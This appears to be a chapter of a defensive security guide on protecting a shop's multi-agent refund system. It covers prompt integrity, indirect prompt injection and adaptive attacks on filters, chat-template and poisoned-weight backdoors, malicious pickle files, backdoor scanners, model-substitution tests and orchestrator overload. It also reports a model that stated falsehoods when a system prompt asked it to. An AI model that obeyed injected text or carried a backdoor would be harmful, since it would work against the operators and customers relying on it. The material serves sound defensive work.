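An altered prompt can affect every request, while a leaked one doesn't change how the refund system works. Operators also use prompts for safety. When Anthropic found some safety problems while testing Claude Mythos 5, it largely dealt with them by updating its chatbot's system prompt. Anyone who removed those updates would weaken the protection without changing the model's weights.

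The model may follow a bad system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it was more likely than recent Claude models to comply with system prompts asking it to state falsehoods.

In July 2025, an outsider used a GitHub token with overly broad permissions to add a malicious prompt to the source code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Amazon then shipped the prompt in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The prompt directed the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a mistake in the added code stopped it from running, and the company replaced the release. The prompt was in program code, but an attacker could alter a separate instruction file in the same way. More recently, the security company Check Point described attackers planting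 configuration files that agents load and trust in session after session, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026).

Version control records who changed each line and lets staff restore an earlier version. It doesn't stop a bad change, so a second person needs to approve any edit to a prompt, instruction file or skill, just as for additions to the training data. The reviewer should read the raw text, as with tool definitions, and any scripts in a skill. Truong-Le and colleagues count malicious instructions and malicious code as separate attacks even when the same file delivers both, because the instructions work only if the model follows them, while the code runs regardless.

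After approval, the release software can sign the file, and each agent can refuse to load a file without a valid signature. This would catch an edit made directly on the server.

If a coding agent can change its own instruction file, a single prompt injection can affect all its later sessions, so organizations should make these files read-only for agents. An agent that reviews an outside contributor's proposed change should load its instructions from the approved branch of the repository, because otherwise the contributor's version of the instruction file would guide the review.

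### How an indirect injection works

An attacker who can't access the system prompt or instruction files can still put instructions in data the agent reads. *CoDeL* (2026) lists demonstrations of this attack through tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents and screenshots. Tool descriptions can also carry the instructions. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can affect every agent that summarises an inbox containing it.

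Truong-Le and colleagues divide attacks on agents into six stages, which can be far apart in time. In the refund system, they might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Someone adds an instruction to a supplier's notice | Control over who can upload |
| Exposure | The retrieval agent finds the notice when a customer mentions a kettle | An allow-list of sources |
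| Interpretation | The model treats the added line as part of its task | Training and filters |
| Action | The orchestrator requests a refund that nobody is owed | Checks in code and narrow permissions |
| Persistence | The orchestrator saves a note repeating the instruction | Controls on memory |
| Detection and recovery | Staff trace the refund to the notice | Logs that record sources |

Injected text can lead an agent to call a tool the user didn't ask for, or to call the right tool with arguments the attacker chose. It can't give the agent a tool or permission it lacks. The attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so the same text has to work with many different requests.

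Attacks now occur outside demonstrations. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes an attack that made Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data through the way it displayed its reply, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

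SmarterArticles cites Check Point figures in which attack detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts Check Point observed. Those detections may include false alarms and researchers' tests, and they don't measure how many attacks worked.

### Filters and adaptive attacks

Many published defences appear effective because researchers tested them on a fixed set of attack texts. A filter can learn the features of those texts without getting better at recognising new ones. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and revises the text.

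Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran adaptive tests on ten defences, covering tasks such as banking, travel and shopping. A language model played the attacker and had six rounds to improve each text. It learned only whether its attempts had succeeded, which a real attacker could often find out, for instance by checking whether money had arrived. These are the results for four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, an old model:

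| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Language model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that screens tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tool calls, plus a model that looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

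With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so even the filters helped. However, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed text the agent needed. DRIFT reduced completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to a document. In the second case, the injected text can look like an ordinary item on a to-do list, so a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect. The shop can reduce this risk by having the orchestrator send the payment agent a specific action and order number, never a request to do whatever a notice recommends.

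The MELON defence checks actions instead of wording. *CoDeL* describes it as running the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, then comparing the actions from both runs. If the agent still tries to pay a refund, for example, the user's request probably wasn't the reason. The second run adds computation to every task.

### Trained resistance

Some recent models resist injection much better by themselves. The security company Gray Swan maintains a test with 1,804 attacks, which people wrote in public competitions and which had worked on several models. Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

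| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The shop's open-weight model needs its own test because the Claude results are weak evidence of how it would perform.

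These attacks are fixed, so the test may underestimate what an attacker could do by adapting to Fable 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse on attacks from competitions in which they were targets, and it reports results only for models that were not targets. The results also depend on which attacks are used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 after 15 attempts as 2.0%, less than half the later figure. Gray Swan updated its test between the two results, and the later runs also used Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers, which sometimes pass a request to an older model.

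Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, but a company that processes thousands of outside documents a day shouldn't treat a 0.1% rate as zero.

Resistance also varies with the kind of work. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with ordinary tools. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported a much larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

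Developers can also train a model against an attacker that keeps improving. In *CoER* (2026), the attacker could inject text several times during a task and adjust to the agent's responses. Training reduced the attacker's success rate from 41.3% to 0.2% and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 39.6% to 76.2%. Few results show security and usefulness improving together. The shop could try the method on its own model, though an attacker unlike those used in training might still succeed more often.

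Even so, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic itself uses other defenses in its products. One checks tool results before the model acts on them, and another can block dangerous tool calls.

### Separating control flow from data flow

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text from choosing a program's control flow, the sequence of steps it takes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values, but it can't call tools or send instructions to the planner. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

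In CaMeL, the user's request is trusted. The shop can't extend that trust to its customers, so its own standing task, to handle a refund claim, would be the trusted request, and the customer's message would be data. The plan could look like this:

```python
claim = extract(message, ["order_number", "reason"])
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number, signed_in_customer)
if within_policy(order, claim.reason):
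    pay_refund(order.number, order.amount_paid)
```

The `extract` step uses the quarantined model, and `within_policy` is ordinary code that applies the approved returns policy. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before `pay_refund` runs, a security policy checks the labels and can require the amount to come from the customer database. Text hidden in the message can't add a step or raise the amount.

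It can still supply a false reason and so influence whether the shop pays. Under the guarantee in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), injected text can't divert the task as long as the quarantined model controls no part of the control flow. The paper also says the design can't handle tasks whose steps come from the untrusted data, such as following a to-do list on a web page.

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction as comparatively modest, based on the original CaMeL tests, and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Both assessments may be right, because Ma and colleagues mostly used small, cheap models, which probably write worse plans.

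Two other designs, Progent and ROPE, were less disruptive, each lowering task completion by at most 7 points. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call for a given request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value to the user. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, and for both designs the rate stayed at or below 11% however open the request was.

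*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents. In its example, an injection in a database passes through one agent to an orchestrator, and both treat it as untrusted data. The shop likewise needs to treat the retrieval agent's summaries of untrusted notices as untrusted, because summarizing a notice doesn't make its content more trustworthy.

A fixed plan suits refunds, which nearly always need the same few steps. It would work much less well for an assistant that answers unusual complaints.

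### One change to the refund system's prompt

Suppose a supplier recalls a kettle, and the support manager wants the orchestrator to deal with recalls faster. A developer proposes revision 42 of its prompt:

```diff
  Ask the account agent to confirm the order before any refund.
+ If a supplier's notice recalls the product, follow the notice
+ and refund without checking the order.
```

The reviewer objects that this gives suppliers' notices the authority of the system prompt. A false notice would no longer need to overcome the model's training, because the shop would have instructed the model to obey it. The two developers agree on a different addition:

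```diff
+ If the retrieval agent reports a recall, tell the customer that
+ a member of staff will reply today. Do not start a refund.
```

They test both drafts on a full copy of the refund system with payments disabled. Testing the orchestrator alone would miss errors that begin in another agent's summary. For the injection test, an attacking model gets several rounds to adapt its notices to each draft. The results below are invented.

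| Test | Revision 41 | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases handled correctly, out of 300 | 287 | 285 | 288 |
| Recall cases handled correctly, out of 40 | 12 | 38 | 37 |
| Wrong refund requests in 200 injection cases | 4 | 31 | 3 |

The first draft is clearly less secure. The difference between four wrong requests and three could easily be chance, so the developers can't claim that the revised draft is more secure than revision 41. The revised draft does handle recalls much better, and they approve it.

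The release software signs revision 42 and uses it for 10% of new conversations. Every log entry records the prompt revision and the model version, since the same prompt may work differently after a model update. Within two days, the number of cases reaching staff rises from 5 a day to 60 because the retrieval agent is reporting ordinary safety leaflets as recalls. The test set contained real recalls but no leaflets.

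The lead developer redeploys revision 41, which takes a few minutes. Ongoing conversations still have revision 42 in their context, so the software restarts them with the old prompt and the customer's messages. The developers add leaflets to the test set before trying again. Staff then search the logs for revision 42 to find customers still waiting for a promised reply.

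## Model files and the integrity of the running model

An approved prompt can produce different behaviour if somebody changes the model. The shop downloaded its model from a public hub, a website where people share models. Someone could have altered the files before the download, or could still alter them on the shop's servers.

### What makes up a deployed model

The weights are by far the largest part of a model, but they do nothing without several other files and programs.

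| Part | What it does | What an alteration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the probability of each next token | Change any behaviour, always or only after a trigger |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights from fine-tuning, such as LoRA | The same, with a much smaller file |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into numbered tokens | Give the model different words from those the customer wrote |
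| Chat template | Joins the system prompt, messages and roles into one sequence | Add instructions or leave out the system prompt |
| Configuration | Sets the model's structure and output settings | Cut replies short or make them more random |
| Loading code | Reads the files into memory | Run other programs on the server |
| Serving software | Runs the model and returns its output | Read or change any request or reply, or use another model |

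The chat template is an easily overlooked part of a model file. In GGUF, a common format that packs the weights, tokenizer settings and template into one file, the template is a small program that runs at every request. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that altered only the templates of 18 models. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, the researchers measured no loss of quality. The altered files also passed every automated scan at Hugging Face, the largest public hub.

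Filters that screen messages for prompt injection don't help here, because the template adds its text after they run. But a template is readable text, and most models share theirs with many others. In April 2026, Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files and only 3,130 distinct templates. The shop could compare its template with the one the model's developer published and have someone read any differences.

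### Three separate questions

Before using a model, the shop needs to check separately whether it has the file the developer published, whether that file is safe to load, and whether the model behaves as intended, because a model can pass one check and fail another.

| Case | Published file? | Safe to load? | Behaves as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data | Yes | Yes | No |
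| An intruder hid a program in the developer's release before publication | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stranger faithfully converted the model to another format | No | Yes | Probably |

If the model's weights are poisoned, a malware scanner would find nothing wrong because the file contains no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats tampered code and poisoned weights as separate problems, with malware scanning as the first defence only against tampered code. If the code has been tampered with, staff could test the model's replies for weeks and find no fault while a hidden program copied the customer database.

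### Signing a model

Signing addresses only the question of whether this is the published file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for it, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. If the shop used it for its fine-tuned model, the steps would be:

1. Software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer, template and configuration.
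2. It lists the hashes in a manifest. Each entry pairs a file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The data lead signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The software saves the signature as a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model, and the shop publishes it alongside the model on its internal file server.
5. Before loading the model, each server checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If anything differs, it refuses to load the model.

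If an intruder edits the chat template on a server that checks the hashes of both the weights and the template, the template's hash won't match and the model won't load. If the operator had signed only the weights, the server would have loaded the altered template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses this gap. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

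The shop has to get the public key from a source it trusts, because an intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace a key stored beside it. Sigstore, a free signing service, is an alternative to managing keys. According to *Sentry* (2025), it combines a login through an existing account, a digital signature and a public log of who signed what. Publishers can check the log for signatures that someone else made in their name. The person checking a model has to specify whose signature to expect, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* do, because otherwise a valid signature from a stranger would pass.

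Signing a model file gives no protection unless the signature is checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that operators still have to arrange for the signature to be checked when a server downloads a model. The shop should build this check into its loading software so that staff can't forget it.

Once the shop fine-tunes the weights, the original developer's signature no longer matches. The shop's own signature then shows that the file is the one the data lead approved, but it doesn't cover the tools that produced the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds this gap in current verification methods generally.

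### Signed weights and converted copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which needs less memory because it stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. A third party usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this shows only who made it. Someone who added a backdoor during the conversion could also sign the result.

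To check a converted copy, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get a file with the same hash. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that none recorded enough information to do this. The main omission was the build environment, such as the compiler and processor settings, which GGUF has no field for. These settings slightly affect rounding, and any difference in the file changes the hash.

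The problem seems to be mostly incomplete record-keeping. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed more than most and repeated the conversion from the published information, but they reproduced none of the common 4-bit files they tried. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly.

The shop can avoid the problem by quantizing its own signed weights and signing the result. It should run its behaviour tests on the quantized copy, because a dishonest developer can prepare weights that turn harmful only after quantization, even when the conversion is done honestly.

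### File formats that can run code

Developers often share models in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, although its dangers have been publicly known since 2011. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any Python function. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can therefore write a file that runs commands when someone loads it. On the shop's server, those commands would have the same access as the program loading the model, which might include an agent's credentials.

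Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022 and outside auditors have reviewed, stores a model's weights and no executable code. The code that defines the model's structure therefore has to come from elsewhere, and if it comes from the same untrusted source, the user again risks running malicious code. Other parts of a model download can also be unsafe. Fogel and colleagues mention a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, that let a malicious chat template run code on the user's computer.

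Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, found them in 9.3%. The format is probably becoming less common in new models, while many older pickle files remain in use. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the repository, so the shop should check which version its software loads.

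A restricted loader allows a pickle file to call only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, includes such a loader, but it would have rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Some libraries turn it off so that their models will load. The researchers' loader, PickleBall, builds its list for each library from that library's source code. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. A user who urgently needs a harmless model that PickleBall won't load may be tempted to bypass it.

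Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues report that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner, DITTO, tracks what each function would be used for as well as its name. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless models and missed none of 92 malicious ones. The researchers assembled this test set themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered while designing DITTO, so DITTO may do worse against methods it wasn't built for.

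In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two libraries that advertise safer loading based on JSON, a plain data format. The flaws still let a model file run code. Keras's maintainers fixed the flaws in their library, but Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider Keras's "safe mode" reliable enough to be a security boundary.

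The shop should therefore load an unfamiliar model for the first time on an isolated machine with no credentials or network access. If the model is in pickle format, staff can convert it to safetensors there and keep only the converted weights.

### Malicious files on public hubs

Attackers upload malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. According to Kellas and colleagues, such models have collected details of the victim's computer, stolen credentials or given the attacker remote control.

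By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Scanners often flag harmless files, so the number of malicious models is probably much smaller. Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 of 8,859 recent pickle files from popular repositories "caution" and only 21 "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues treated the "unsafe" files as false alarms in their tests. Malicious files therefore seem rare among popular models, but they may be more common among obscure ones or among copies whose names imitate a well-known developer's.

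Digregorio and colleagues reviewed five hubs, and only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. Its scanners missed files that exploited the new Keras and Skops flaws, so a clean scan there is useful but doesn't guarantee that a file is safe.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Signatures and safe file formats cannot reveal a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned data, and behaviour tests will probably miss one with a rare trigger. Microsoft researchers therefore tried to recover the trigger from the model itself.

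Their scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on the observation that backdoored models often memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then collects 510 outputs with different settings for randomness. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
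2. It finds pieces of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. With a real trigger, the model tends to pay little attention from the question to the trigger, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

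The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact. On one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger always produced the same hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code after the trigger, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none on 13 clean models about one time in 18, so a hub that scanned thousands of models would need a better estimate.

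The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that the shop uses only through a provider. It is also designed for triggers that are fixed text. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Its last step checks for a fixed output or insecure code, and a backdoor that made the shop's agents skip the order check would produce neither. The shop could replace that step with its own measure, such as how often the model requests a refund without looking up the order.

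The assumption about memorization may not hold for subtler backdoors. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, applied the idea to a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs that the model had memorized the poisoned data. In their own method, they train a second model, which they assume is clean, to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the backdoor. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

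The method produces a ranked list of suspicious topics for a person to read, so it has no simple detection rate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a well-known test model with a fixed trigger, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers included some topics close to the triggers in the list because they expected any large collection to contain them. A defender with a narrower collection might get nothing useful.

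Other scanners examine the weights without running the model. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. It found none of 16 backdoors when the attacker knew how it worked and placed the changes in weights it didn't examine. *TokenScanner* (2026), which scans adapters for image-generating models, raised no false alarms on clean adapters trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones, but this is weak evidence about adapters for language models.

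A detection is therefore much more informative than a clean scan. If a scanner recovers a phrase that makes the model misbehave, staff can confirm this by typing the phrase. If it finds nothing, the model may still have a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't detect.

### Pinning a version and testing for changes

Suppose the shop stops running its own model and rents one from a provider. It can no longer hash or scan the weights. Each request names a model, but the text the provider returns could have come from any model.

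Version pinning means requesting a specific version, usually one with a date or number in its name, instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. The shop can then choose when to upgrade and can test the new version first. It has to trust the provider to serve the requested version honestly and competently, because the provider also writes the version label in the reply. The provider may still change the serving software or safety filters around a pinned model. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the shop needs its tests ready before then.

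Regression tests repeat the same cases at regular intervals to find changes in behaviour. The shop could run its 300 ordinary refund cases every night, with payments disabled. If the model handled 287 cases correctly last week and 284 tonight, the difference could easily be chance. A fall to 265 would be hard to explain by chance, and the shop should hold back refunds while staff investigate. Staff can't determine from the tests whether the provider changed the model, its settings or something else.

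### Testing for silent substitution

A provider might secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model to save money. Some providers openly pass certain requests to another model for safety reasons, but an undisclosed change of model makes the shop's earlier tests unreliable.

Asking a model to identify itself is an unreliable check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually identify their model family but not their size or whether they were quantized. A hidden system prompt could also make one model claim to be another. Software that recognizes models by their writing style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized copy of the same model. Comparing the probabilities of individual tokens is more reliable, but some providers don't return those probabilities.

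*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs that copy and measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. A token's surprisal is −ln p, the same formula as its loss in training. The model's own probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect on average and how much it should vary, and the score for a reply is:

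z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(total variance)

If a reply has a total surprisal of 50, the expected total is 30, and the variance is 25, then z = (50 − 30) ÷ √25 = 4, which is unusually high. One such reply proves little, because an honest provider might use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The test therefore starts by finding the temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

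The researchers tested two open-weight models on 26 provider endpoints that they considered honest. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any endpoint. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check of their settings, so they couldn't entirely rule out substitution. At the highest rate, an organization testing weekly would expect three or four false alarms a year, so it should repeat a positive test before accusing a provider.

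In simulations where a provider used a different model to answer 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was closely related to the claimed model. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same size, and the test never detected it at the 10% rate, even with 400 requests. When the substitute answered 25% of requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time with 200 requests. A provider trying to avoid detection might well choose such a substitute, although a model of the same size would probably save it less money than a smaller one.

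*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could detect unusual test queries and send only those to the real model, so the shop should test with realistic customer messages mixed into its normal traffic. If the model is closed, the shop has no weights to compare against, but it can save replies from the first week and test later ones against them. This may show that something has changed, but not which model the shop was originally getting.

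### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce evidence of what is running inside a protected area of memory. The processor hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the serving software also hashes the weights before loading them, the signed evidence can cover the model too. The shop would compare these hashes with published ones and send its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Without that connection, the provider could show evidence from one machine and process the requests on another.

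Cai and colleagues consider this a promising way to prove which model a provider is using. It takes less computing power than purely mathematical proofs, which are still very slow for large models. However, the provider has to offer it, and for a closed model the shop has to rely on the developer's claim that a given hash belongs to the advertised version.

| Check | What a good result shows | What the shop still takes on trust |
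|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The shop requested a particular version | That the provider used it |
| Regression tests | The tested behaviour has not noticeably changed | Behaviour outside the tests |
| Substitution test | The replies fit the claimed model | That there is no very similar substitute, and that the provider did not recognize the test |
| Hardware attestation | The expected software and weights were loaded on a genuine chip | The chip's manufacturer, the published hashes and the security of the software |

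Even perfect attestation would not show how a model behaves. It could prove that the provider is running exactly the model it advertised, but that model might contain a backdoor.

### Theft of weights

A company that sells access to a closed model can lose much of its investment if someone copies the weights. It can't revoke stolen weights as it could a stolen key. The thief can run the model without paying, train away its safety behaviour, and practise attacks on it without the developer noticing.

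The shop has less to lose because anyone can download the model it started from. Its fine-tuned weights are still sensitive, since they may reveal details from customers' conversations and let an attacker test injections against an exact copy of the shop's model. Only the serving software and the two administrators should be able to read the weights, and the shop should encrypt its backups.

Limits on outgoing data help protect large files. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so copying it over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take more than 13 hours, which gives staff some time to notice. But if the shop's fine-tuning is in a separate 200-megabyte adapter, a thief could copy the adapter in less than three minutes and download the rest of the model from the public hub.

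## Orchestrators and protection against overload

Someone who took over the shop's orchestrator could pay out refunds, because the other three agents act on its instructions. Copying the shop's model wouldn't give a thief that ability. The orchestrator also determines how much work each customer's message starts, so a fault or an attack there can keep every customer waiting and leave the shop with a large bill.

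### What the orchestrator holds

| What it holds | Example | What someone could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Task state | Order 7316: order confirmed, refund not yet requested | Mark a claim as checked, or have a refund paid twice |
| Routing rules | Product recalls go to staff | Send recalls straight to the payment agent |
| Agent list | Names and addresses of the other three agents | Replace the retrieval agent with a program that approves every claim |
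| Budgets | 25p of model use per claim | Remove the limit and run up costs, or set it to zero and stop the service |

The shop's orchestrator consists of a model, which reads the customer's message and proposes the next step, and ordinary software, which stores the items in the table and calls the other agents. Because anyone can send text to the model, the model shouldn't be able to write to any of these items directly. It can propose asking the account agent about order 7316, for example, and the software then checks whether the rules allow that call.

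An intruder who controls the software doesn't need to steal the payment key, because the payment agent becomes a confused deputy and makes the payments with its own key. The refund checks still limit each payment, so the likely result is a long series of refunds that each look normal.

ASD's ACSC recommends dividing duties between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another. At the shop, the retrieval agent is a reader and the payment agent is an actuator. Separating them would give little protection if the retrieval agent could call the payment agent directly, so the agent list should also record which agents each agent may call. Authentication then establishes which agent is calling, and the call is accepted only if the list allows it.

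Routing rules and budgets affect the agents as much as code does, yet they may sit on a settings page that many employees can open. The shop should require a second person to approve changes to them, as it does for prompts. No agent should be able to raise its own budget or add an agent to the list.

### Checking task state and results

The Five Eyes guidance also calls for cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions and constraints. When the kettle claim arrives, the shop's authorization server could look up the order and sign a statement that the task is a refund claim on order 7316, for at most £39, with a budget of 25p. The payment agent would check the signature before acting and reject a claim that an intruder had changed to £390 in the orchestrator's database. As with signed datasets, the key has to be stored separately from what it protects, so it stays on the authorization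 server.

The software can restrict how a task's progress changes, even though nobody can sign that progress in advance. A claim might move from "received" to "order confirmed", "rule found", "refund requested" and "paid", in that order. The software records "paid" only with a transaction number from the payment company, so a model that wrongly reports a payment can't close the case. The agencies also suggest comparing an agent's current objective with an approved baseline before it acts, which could catch a refund task that had become a change of address.

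Results passed between agents also need checking. The account agent should return fixed fields, such as the order number, amount and date, which software can compare with the order records. ASD's ACSC suggests confirming critical facts against several sources and having redundant agents check each other. Redundant agents would be a weak check at the shop because all its agents run on the same model, so a notice that misled one would probably mislead another.

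If the retrieval agent fails to answer, the orchestrator's model may write a plausible returns rule of its own. To prevent this, the software should record an explicit error and hold the claim.

### How one message becomes many tasks

Counting requests is a poor way to control the load on an agent system, because a one-line message can start dozens of model and tool calls, and the operator may not know how many until the task ends. It works for web servers because they usually do a small and fairly predictable amount of work for each page.

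Suppose the shop lets every agent split its task into three parts and start an agent for each. With four layers below the orchestrator, one message produces 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agent runs. A depth limit of two reduces this to 1 + 3 + 9 = 13.

Retries make the tree larger, because an agent that repeats a failed sub-task also repeats everything beneath it. The table is based on at most one retry per sub-task.

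| Depth limit | Runs with no failures | Average runs if 10% of attempts fail | Runs if every sub-task needs both attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 15 | 43 |
| 3 | 40 | 51 | 259 |
| 4 | 121 | 170 | 1,555 |

At depth four, occasional failures add about 40% to the work. If a service that all the agents use goes down, retries can multiply the work by almost 13, just when the system is least able to handle it.

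Engineers estimate how many tasks will be running at once with Little's law:

work in progress = arrival rate × time per task

If ten requests arrive each second and each takes 6 seconds, they occupy 60 places on average. If each takes 60 seconds, they occupy 600. This calculation, Little's law, assumes that the system keeps up with its arrivals. If the shop has only 100 places, all filled with 60-second requests, it finishes about 1.7 requests a second while 10 arrive. After a minute, roughly 500 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait about five minutes for a place.

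An attacker can cause this by slowing only a small share of requests. If 5% of the requests take 10 minutes and the rest still take 6 seconds, the slow ones occupy 300 places and the others 57.

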